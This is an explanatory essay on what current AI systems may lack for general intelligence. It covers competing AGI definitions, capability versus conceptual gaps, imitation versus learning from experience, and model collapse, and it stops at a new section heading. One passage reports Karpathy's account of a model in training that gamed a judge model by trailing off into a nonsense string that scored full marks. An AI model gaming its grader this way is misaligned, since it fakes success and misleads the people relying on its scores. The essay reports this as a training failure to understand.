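# What Current AI Systems Lack for General Intelligence: The Main Candidate Answers and How to Compare Them

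## Current AI systems, general intelligence and what counts as a conceptual gap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The strongest systems of late 2026 write large programs and prove hard theorems, yet they fail at work that a competent office employee completes in an ordinary week. Researchers explain this mismatch in different ways. Some think one idea is missing: a way to learn from experience instead of from other people's writing, a way to keep learning after training, a connection between words and the world, practical know-how, or a different kind of network. Others think no single idea is missing and that more computing power, data and patient engineering will be enough. To judge between these explanations, a reader needs to know how current systems work and what people mean when they call something "missing"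 from them.

### How developers build and run a current system

Nearly all the leading systems are large language models, built on a neural network design called the transformer. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect text from the web and digitised books and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 0.11 if p was 0.9. The program uses gradient descent to work out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it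 slightly that way. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas says the task forces a model to pick up a good deal of knowledge about the world.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers put it through a second stage, called post-training. Part of post-training uses ratings of the model's answers by people and, increasingly, by other models. The rest is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. For example, the model tries many times to repair a faulty program, a checker runs and scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. This works very well for code and mathematics, where a machine can check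 the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes this limit.

After training, the developers freeze the weights and release the model. Henning stresses in *Continual Learning* that today's models cannot update their own weights after release. All users share the same weights, and no conversation changes them. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so any later information has to come from outside its weights.

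That route is the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, has a window of one million tokens, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. The window holds the user's request and any documents. The model adds its output one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can often set how much of this reasoning they want, and Opus 5 has five levels.

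Text alone has no effect outside a model's context window, so developers give models tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to run code or open a web page, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the window. Tools also provide a kind of memory, because the model can save notes to a file that the software loads again after the original text has dropped out of the window. A model that works through a task by acting and reading the results is called an agent.

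Developers call the software around the model its harness. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists its jobs as assembling the prompt, giving access to tools, managing memory and recovering from errors. The nonprofit ARC Prize ran one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, through its interactive puzzle games with two harnesses, keeping the weights and reasoning setting the same. The score rose from 62.7% with the first harness to 98.6% with the second, which kept the model's earlier reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. So a claim that a model cannot do something is nearly always about that model in a particular harness.

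### What these systems can do in late 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the newest Claude model with designing three working electronic devices from scratch, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In another demonstration, the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to produce what Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes as a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, storage, windows and an installer.

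Results on everyday research work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure is 35%, up from 13%. Agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a training run but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a model to users.

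Judgment lags further behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added to its tests in November 2026. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

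### Three definitions and the gap each one leaves

Executives of Nvidia and OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a definition, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The term has always been loose. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and Ben Goertzel and a small group of researchers later adopted it to contrast with narrow programs, such as those that could only play chess. They used it mainly to mean breadth. Musser notes that breadth and level are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Most people now use the term to mean both, at roughly the human level, but disagree about how to measure it.

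One definition of general intelligence is based on paid work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which Ballerano (2026) cites in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this to mean that an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. Current systems do not meet that standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none reached the level that Epoch expects of an employee.

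In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents inside OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents inside Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Projections from benchmarks would put the OpenAI figure at almost nine hours, 33 times as long. Part of this difference comes from how the tasks are timed. The benchmark times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long, which would reduce the difference to a factor of about three. The rest plausibly arises because real work is messy, with vague instructions and no automatic checks. On the economic definition, then, the gap is mostly a lack of reliability in work that is hard to grade.

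A second answer draws on human intelligence testing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results by looking at which scores rise and fall together. They weight each ability at 10% and specify tasks to test it. They scored two OpenAI models as follows.

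| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | What the tasks cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
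| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten abilities account for the whole gain of 30 points, while storage, retrieval and speed did not change. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and they call developers' ways of getting around it "capability contortions". For example, developers use a very long context window in place of lasting memory, and a search tool in place of dependable recall. These substitutes can make a system look more general than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues think the long window fails on tasks that need days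 or weeks of accumulated context.

The totals are open to question because the equal weights are a choice, the tasks are in English and leave out physical skill, and different graders could arrive at different scores. Henning also cites a critique by Fourati (2025), who objects to averaging the ten abilities. The objection is a serious one because an ordinary average lets strength in mathematics make up for a total lack of storage. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together before taking the root, so GPT-5's zero for storage makes its total zero. The same ten scores therefore put GPT-5 somewhat more than halfway to AGI or at zero, depending on whether abilities can substitute for one another, and psychology does not settle that question for machines. The scores are also old, and the Hendrycks and colleagues project page still listed only these two models in August 2026. Todd, writing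 when GPT-5.4 was current, expected it to score better in a good harness, above all on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

ARC Prize asks a different question again: how well does a system learn? It defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Knowledge that a system already has counts for nothing here, and efficiency means how much experience it needs. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of game levels, though it does not call Astra AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Outside such worlds the comparison can look very different. A writer for the news site Transformer, in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, learned to drive in 50 supervised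 hours, while the self-driving system of the company Waymo has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. (The learner also brought years of seeing and moving about to the first lesson, so the raw ratio flatters people somewhat.)

A system could meet one of these definitions and fail the others. A system that forgets but keeps excellent notes might do most paid desk work and still score zero on memory storage. A system with a perfect psychometric score could still lack the specialised know-how that many jobs require, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude it. A system that learns extremely well might know almost nothing at first. Two researchers who name different gaps may therefore disagree only about what counts as general intelligence.

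### A missing capability, a missing idea, a missing resource

Even once general intelligence is defined, "missing" can mean different things. A capability gap is something a system cannot do, and anyone can observe it from outside. A conceptual gap is a missing idea or kind of mechanism, hypothesized to cause a capability gap. The rival hypothesis is a resource gap, meaning that known methods would suffice if developers had more computing power, more or better data, or more engineering time.

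Suppose an agent has a month to design, run and write up a study, and in the third week it repeats an experiment it had ruled out in the first. The capability gap is obvious, but it could have any of several causes.

Memory is the obvious candidate. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second. At that speed, nonstop writing fills a million-token window in a little over five hours, and a month of it would fill about 137 windows. The harness has to condense or discard nearly everything, so the reason for ruling out the experiment may have been lost. A longer window might fix this, which would make the gap a matter of computing power. Better note-keeping might also fix it, which would make the gap an engineering problem. Or perhaps no amount of notes can replace a system whose weights change with experience, in which case the gap is conceptual.

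Even with perfect notes, an agent could still fail through an accumulation of small errors. A month of office hours contains about 53 three-hour pieces of work. To have an even chance of getting them all right without repairs, the agent must succeed on about 98.7% of such pieces, but OpenAI reports 46% on tasks of about that length. People are not that reliable either, but they notice mistakes and go back to fix them. An agent might learn to do the same through more reinforcement learning on long tasks. However, a month-long project gives feedback only once a month, and it is an open question whether a laboratory can pay for enough of that feedback or needs a new way of learning from so little. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the weak spots OpenAI reports include research judgment and planning experiments, both of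 which depend on this slow feedback.

The cause may even lie outside the model. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tools that broke.

Trends help a little in telling these apart. If performance climbs steadily as developers add resources, a missing idea looks less likely. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Henning contrasts this kind of trend with continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after the main training), where there was no progress to extrapolate from. Neither pattern is conclusive, though. Laboratories add new ideas as well as new computers, so a smooth curve can reflect a series of conceptual advances. And a test that gives credit only for complete success can stay at zero while systems improve at parts of the task.

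It can also be unclear whether a gap is conceptual when someone has proposed a solution that has not yet been shown to work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could be a small add-on set of weights that the system keeps adjusting with experience. If that is right, the idea exists and only engineering remains. Henning thinks nobody understands how to approach the problem mechanistically, which would make it a conceptual gap in the full sense. They agree about what the systems cannot do but disagree about how much of the solution is already known.

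Some people think current AI systems already have the raw intelligence and lack only the scaffolding around it. Todd rejects this because some of the failures look like failures of raw skill. Todd adds that even if the claim were true, building the scaffolding would be a large part of the problem.

### Which gap is the main one

"Main" is also ambiguous. The main gap could be the one that blocks the most tasks, which depends on whether one counts tasks by wages or by mental abilities. It could be the one that is hardest to close. Slowness could rank high in the first sense and low in the second, because it rules out many real-time jobs but faster hardware and better software keep reducing it. Or the main gap could be the one whose closing would close others. Henning's distinction between memory and learning illustrates this third sense. A system that stores and retrieves every fact may still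 learn nothing general from those facts, whereas a system that learns from experience has to retain some of it. Closing the learning gap would therefore go a long way towards closing the memory gap, but closing the memory gap would not do the same for learning.

People who argue about the main gap seldom say what they mean by it, and the candidates are at different levels. The publication Transformer divides the sceptics into those who blame the structure of the network and those who blame the way developers train it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is in the first group and is building systems that predict the consequences of actions in an abstract internal model. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is in the second. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, asks how words come to be about anything.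 Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects to how much text current models must be trained on before they are useful. Agüera y Arcas thinks language already made general ability possible, and that models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

| Candidate gap | One holder | Failure that it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience instead of others' outputs | Richard Sutton | Models predict what a person would say next, not what will happen next |
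| Learning after training | Henning | Whatever falls out of the context window is lost, and experience does not improve the system |
| Grounded meaning | Stevan Harnad | Fluent talk about things that the system has no contact with |
| Procedural knowledge and efficient learning of skills | Joscha Bach | Systems need most of the internet to reach skills that people acquire from far less |
| A different architecture | Yann LeCun | Unreliable planning over long tasks with many steps |
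| No single missing idea | Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Scattered weak spots, which tools and further work can fill |

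## Learning from the outputs of people and other models instead of from experience

A language model gets nearly all of its knowledge from what people and other models have produced, such as books, web pages, program code and marked answers. An animal gets much of its knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Richard Sutton thinks this difference is the main problem with current AI. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that a real model of the world would have to predict events. Many researchers accept his description of how the models learn but reject his criticism.

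### What next-token training copies

Suppose the words "the capital of Australia is" turn up many times in the training text, and 70% of the authors go on to write Canberra while 30% write Sydney. Let q be the probability that the model gives to Canberra, with the rest on Sydney. Its average error, using the −log p of pretraining, is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The average error is smallest, at 0.61, when the model gives the right answer a probability of q = 0.7. A model that is almost sure of the right answer, with q = 0.99, has an average error of 1.39. Gradient descent would therefore push this more accurate model back towards the mixture of right and wrong answers in its training data.

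The same holds for any text. Write P for the probabilities with which authors choose the next token in some context, and Q for the model's probabilities. The average error is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two terms:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the authors are, and changing the weights cannot reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how far the model is from the authors, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Training can only reduce this divergence, so a perfectly trained model would imitate the authors exactly.

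A model that perfectly imitated its training text would be more capable than that sounds. It would have to infer from the context what sort of author is writing, so in text that reads like an encyclopaedia it would give nearly all the probability to Canberra as Australia's capital. Post-training can then steer the model towards imitating careful authors. The model can also draw on what all its sources knew, which is more than any one of them knew. Some text also records events more than opinions. For example, to predict the next line in the log of a crashed program, a model has to predict what the machine did.

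Patel argued to Sutton that next-token prediction is a prediction about what comes next, followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." This is correct for pretraining. Whatever the model predicts, the next stretch of context comes from the document, so the model never sees the results of its own guess. A log of somebody else's crash can teach it a good deal about crashes in general, but not which of its own habits cause them.

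### Where the copying stops

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of an author's text. Each pretraining step adjusts the weights to raise log Q for the token the author wrote. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step raises log Q for whatever the model produced, in proportion to a reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the model in effect imitates its own successes. If a checker rewards Canberra and not Sydney, the extra information it provides moves q from 0.7 towards 1, which pretraining on the same text could not do.

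According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error against the checker. Its predecessor AlphaZero learned chess and Go by self-play, in which the program plays against itself, the rules determine the winner, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with strategies so new that they changed how people play.

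Silver and Sutton call the human ratings used in post-training "human prejudgement", because the rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor, or tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. People can still supply these rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was dry is giving feedback from the agent's environment, whereas an expert who judges only the recipe is not. By this standard, much of what developers call reinforcement learning is still imitation, because the model learns to match a rater's taste.

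Using one model to grade another's work can fail badly. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, describes a model being trained on mathematics whose scores from a judge model suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the judge's training data and that the judge happened to give full marks. Developers can add such strings to the training data, but the new judge will still wrongly reward others.

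Even a reliable checker gives little information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. A pass or fail carries at most one bit on average, and only 0.47 bits if the model passes one time in ten. The training program then strengthens or weakens every step by the same amount, so it also strengthens the wrong turns in a successful attempt. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the work after solving a hard problem and decide which parts had helped.

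### Human data as a head start or as a trap

Learning from consequences is impractical at the beginning because an untrained network almost never succeeds, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose the network completes some task by luck once in a billion attempts. A million attempts then give it about one chance in a thousand of succeeding even once. If pretraining on human text raises the rate to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts yield about ten successes. Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI, on an early project to train agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The rewards were too sparse and the agents did not learn. Developers now successfully train the same kind of agent by starting from a language model.

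Sutton does not accept that this makes language models a good starting point. One argument is that a prior belief must be about something that can turn out true or false, and a system with no goal has no right thing to say, so it cannot have prior knowledge of what that is. This seems weak once a developer attaches a checker, because the pretrained model's 0.7 on Canberra then functions as a prior, and AlphaProof also began with human proofs. Sutton's second argument, from the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, is that methods relying on human knowledge have kept losing to methods that scale with computation. One could in principle start with human knowledge and add the scalable method later, but Sutton told Patel that in practice people get locked into the first approach and others overtake them.

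The historical argument deserves more weight, though its best examples are games. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents never made the jump from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Language models did, by learning from human data. Silver and Sutton also think that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation for learning from experience, a milder position than Sutton took with Patel. They argue for moving on because imitation can't take an agent beyond what people already know. An agent that had learned to reason from the texts of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and copying the same texts better would not have corrected it. People had to make hypotheses and run experiments to find better explanations.

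Karpathy replied that the animals Sutton admires are born with much of their ability. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, an ability that came from evolution rather than trial and error. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but developers can train a model to imitate internet documents, which also gives it a great deal of ability before it starts to learn from rewards. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution". Patel objected that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but argued that pretraining both stores facts and builds the circuits that let a model pick up a new pattern from the text in front of it. The stored facts may get in the way, so Karpathy would like to remove most of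 them and keep only a "cognitive core".

So they disagree about what pretraining leaves behind. If it leaves mostly a stock of answers, Sutton is right and more imitation only adds to the stock. If it also leaves an ability to learn, imitation has done for models what evolution did for the zebra. How laboratories spend money is some evidence for Sutton. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that billions of dollars go to doctors and other experts for example answers, which developers then train models to imitate. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote specialists' rules by hand. Patel adds that people do not need to rehearse every piece of software before they start a job. However, as he grants for browsers and terminals, a company that serves millions of users saves money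 by teaching its model a common tool once, even if the model could have learned it on the job. Better evidence for Sutton is that no one has found an efficient way to teach models the many other skills that are specific to one company or laboratory.

Sutton's alternative is an agent called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as a reinforcement learner that builds a model of its world, plans with that model, and keeps learning in all its parts. OaK is still a research programme and has not demonstrated anything like the breadth of a language model.

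### Watching, acting and choosing between them

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) treats both sides as half right. It distinguishes learning by observation, which it calls System A, from learning by action, which it calls System B. Babies do a lot of System A learning. At six months they can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones, and by nine months, after seeing mostly people, they have specialised in human faces. Children learn to walk through System B. They roll, crawl and fall over until they find a way that works, rather than starting by copying the adults around them.

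The two systems have complementary strengths. System A can handle huge amounts of data and find abstract structure in it, but it has no way to decide what to observe next and struggles to tell causes from correlations. System B can tell them apart by intervening, and it can find solutions nobody has thought of, but it needs enormous numbers of attempts and a well-defined reward. When the two are combined, System A gives System B a compressed picture of the situation and a model in which to try out plans, while System B's actions provide System A with better data than it would get by passive observation.

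A third component, System M, would decide when to watch, when to act and when to go over old memories. It would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and switch the other two components on and off accordingly. In current AI, engineers make these decisions. They choose the data and plan in advance one long phase of observation (pretraining), followed by a separate phase of action (reinforcement learning). On this view, current AI lacks control over its own learning more than it lacks experience. Dupoux and colleagues would build this control by imitating evolution. An outer loop would adjust the starting design, and each design would go through a whole simulated lifetime of learning before it was scored. Each lifetime would provide one data point, and they expect to need millions. They have not run such an experiment, and they think fully autonomous learners are probably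 decades away.

This view is closer to Sutton's than it looks. Sutton told Patel that animals have basic processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, which are roughly Systems A and B. He objects to learning by being told what to do. In these terms, a language model runs System A on unusual data, since it observes what other agents wrote about the world and very little of the world itself.

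### Models that learn from other models

A growing share of training data comes from other models, partly because the supply of human text is limited. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the stock of public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, will be fully used between 2026 and 2032. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion.

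In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. At each position in a text, the teacher can give a probability for every possible next token, while a document gives only one token, so the student learns much more. Karpathy thinks almost every good small model comes from distillation. By the equation above, though, the student moves towards the teacher's distribution, including its errors, and copies the teacher instead of a human author.

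The simplest case of a model learning from its own output, or that of its predecessors, is a bell curve refitted repeatedly to its own samples. We first draw n numbers from a distribution with variance σ² and fit a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. On average, this is smaller than their squared distance from the true mean by σ²/n, the variance of the sample mean. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore (1 − 1/n)σ². We then discard the data, draw n new numbers from the fitted curve and fit again. Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^t of the original. For n = 100 and t = 100, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

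The average overstates how much variance a typical run keeps, because a few runs with a wide spread pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance. The fitted mean also drifts, and in this example its average squared error exactly equals the 63% of the variance that is lost on average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes each estimate of the variance right on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. They call the general process model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose an expression makes up one in a million tokens, and the next model learns from a million tokens that the last one wrote. There is a 37% chance that the expression is missing from those tokens. If it is missing, no later generation can recover it.

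Shumailov and colleagues also tested this on a small language model, tuning it first on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on the previous generation's output. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the second model produced text about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Yet the overall damage was moderate: Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the error rose, fell again and levelled out between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. The damage was minor when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

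The main reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers can keep the old data when they add synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training sequences of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous set, the error grew with every round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. A growing collection made only of synthetic stories still made the models worse, so size alone did not explain the result. For simple linear models, the paper proves that the error under accumulation stays below a fixed limit, because the noise from the i-th round shrinks roughly as 1/i², and these terms add up to a finite total. Image models still got slowly worse and lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" children's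 stories, so keeping a fixed starting set protected the language models even though people had not written it.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out in full the case of a bell curve fitted by a modeller who keeps all the data and cannot tell real from synthetic. Starting from 100 samples, the expected variance never drops below 98% of the true variance, however many synthetic rounds follow. To converge on the true distribution, the model also needs fresh real data. If r is the real share of each new batch and w is the batch's share of all data collected so far, the model converges exactly when the sum of r × w over all rounds is infinite. With equal batches, w falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the round number, so a constant 1% of real data is enough because the sum of 0.01/t grows without limit. If the real share also falls as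 1/t, the sum is finite and some error remains forever. Even when the model does converge, it can do so very slowly, and learning slows down once more than half of each batch is synthetic.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data grow, which appears to contradict the bounded-error results. The conflict is partly about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and two research groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. The 0.1% result concerns a model that stops getting better with scale, while the bounded-error results concern a model that does not keep getting worse, so both can be true. The 0.1% result is more worrying for a laboratory that counts on scale, though the improvement of models trained on so much synthetic text suggests that careful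 selection avoids most of the problem.

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). They argue from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every simulation leaves most of it out. The Next Web quotes Sutton as adding in the same conversation that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". Somebody also has to decide which data to generate, so the data still depends on that person's judgment.

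Apart from chance variation, a model's unfiltered samples contain nothing the model did not already have. Anything synthetic data adds must come from an outside source, such as a stronger teacher, a document that the model rewrites, or a checker that discards wrong answers. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines the use of such checkers. Sutton and Javed are therefore right about synthetic data with no outside source, but their objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a machine can verify the results and laboratories use a lot of synthetic data. The objection still holds for judgments about other people's minds, for which there is no checker.

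Verifying a model's outputs does not fix their lack of variety. Karpathy describes the output of language models as "silently collapsed", meaning that each sample looks fine but the samples are far too similar. ChatGPT, for example, tells only about three different jokes. A model asked to reflect on a book chapter ten times will produce much the same reflection each time, so training on the reflections teaches it little. Laboratories have done little about this, perhaps because most users want one good answer rather than ten different ones.

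### Learning from others as a skill

Sutton's complaint assumes that copying is a poor way to become intelligent. Patel raised with him the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution, which suggests otherwise. Someone in the Arctic cannot work out from first principles how to make bait, find and kill a seal, and prepare the meat safely. That knowledge built up over many generations, and each person learns it by imitating elders and perhaps making small changes. Sutton agreed with this account but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

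The evidence on children supports each of them in part. Sutton denies that infants imitate, and Dupoux and colleagues report that early babbling does not resemble the speech around the child and occurs even in children with hearing loss. But they also report well-documented imitation in older children and in several other species. For artificial general intelligence, though, the squirrel seems the wrong standard, because the usual definitions involve tasks, such as writing contracts or diagnosing illness, that people learn mostly from other people. Tests of those tasks measure language and culture, even if these are only a veneer.

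The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues describe language models as cultural technologies that, like writing and libraries, pass on what people have already found out. On this view, we should expect models to imitate, and the interesting question is what human learners do with a library that models do not.

Human learners choose whom to believe. Children learn more from people who have proved reliable, and psychologists call the habit of checking sources epistemic vigilance. Dupoux and colleagues point out that in AI the data scientists do the checking, so the system never learns to. Checking sources can make a large difference. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a learner knows that authors of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, independently of one another. Ten of them write about it and split seven to three. A model that copies them gives the majority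 answer a probability of 70%. A learner who treats each author's answer as evidence calculates odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

That calculation depends on two things that the ten texts do not contain. The learner has to know that the authors are independent, because ten websites that copied an eleventh count as only one source, and text from the same few models adds to this problem. It also has to know the 70% figure, which somebody can only find by checking some answers against the facts. Learning well from others therefore seems to require a little experience of one's own, enough to know who is worth copying. That is a smaller gap than the one Sutton describes, and it might be easier to close.

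Culture also accumulates over generations, and model collapse is only one possible outcome. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses generations of simple networks in which each learns a language from the output of the one before. The theory predicts that the language can settle into a stable, structured form instead of decaying. These networks are far simpler than a language model, so the analysis would have to be extended to more realistic ones before anyone could rely on it. Karpathy identifies a similar gap, which is that models do not write books for other models to read and be shocked by. The thousand agents that built an operating system together in 2026 divided up a job, but culture would require what they learned to reach the agents on the next job.

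### How to tell whether a system has surpassed its sources

Outperforming a person doesn't show that a model has learned from experience. As in the witness example, a learner that sensibly pools what ten mediocre authors wrote can outperform all ten without making any new observations. A model can likewise beat the best expert in a field by having read more than the expert has.

A result found in no source is better evidence if something other than human opinion confirms it. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 meet this standard because a proof checker certified them. They show that a system that starts from human text can go beyond it, but they don't refute Sutton's position. He told Patel in 2025 that mathematics is a special case, because a theorem follows from its assumptions by computation, while the consequences of an action in the world have to be learned. Evidence against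 this position would have to come from a field like chemistry or medicine. The three working electronic devices that Anthropic credits to its newest model are a start, although circuit simulators make electronics one of the easier cases.

One could also train a model only on text from before, say, 1890 and see whether it can derive the physics of the following decades from the published measurements. If it could, then text contains more information about the world than Sutton believes. If it could do so only after running its own experiments, Silver and Sutton's point about outdated methods of thought would look right. Even a few later documents in the training data would spoil the test by revealing the answers.

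Current models are weak at work that cannot be checked automatically. This is some evidence that imitation takes a system only so far and that it must learn the rest from the consequences of its actions. But the same weakness could arise because developers have not yet built enough automatic checkers, which is a matter of money and time.

A more direct experiment would compare doing with reading. One copy of a model would work on a long project, choosing its own actions and seeing the results. Another copy would read an expert's log of a comparable project, at the same length. Both would then work on new tasks in the same field and, before every action, state how probable they think each outcome is. Their forecasts would be scored with −log p, the measure used in pretraining. If the copy that acted forecasts clearly better, it learned something from its own mistakes that it could not have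 learned from other people's records. If the copy that read the log does just as well, a good record of someone else's experience is nearly as useful as having the experience, and most of Sutton's case against imitation fails.

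## Learning that continues after training

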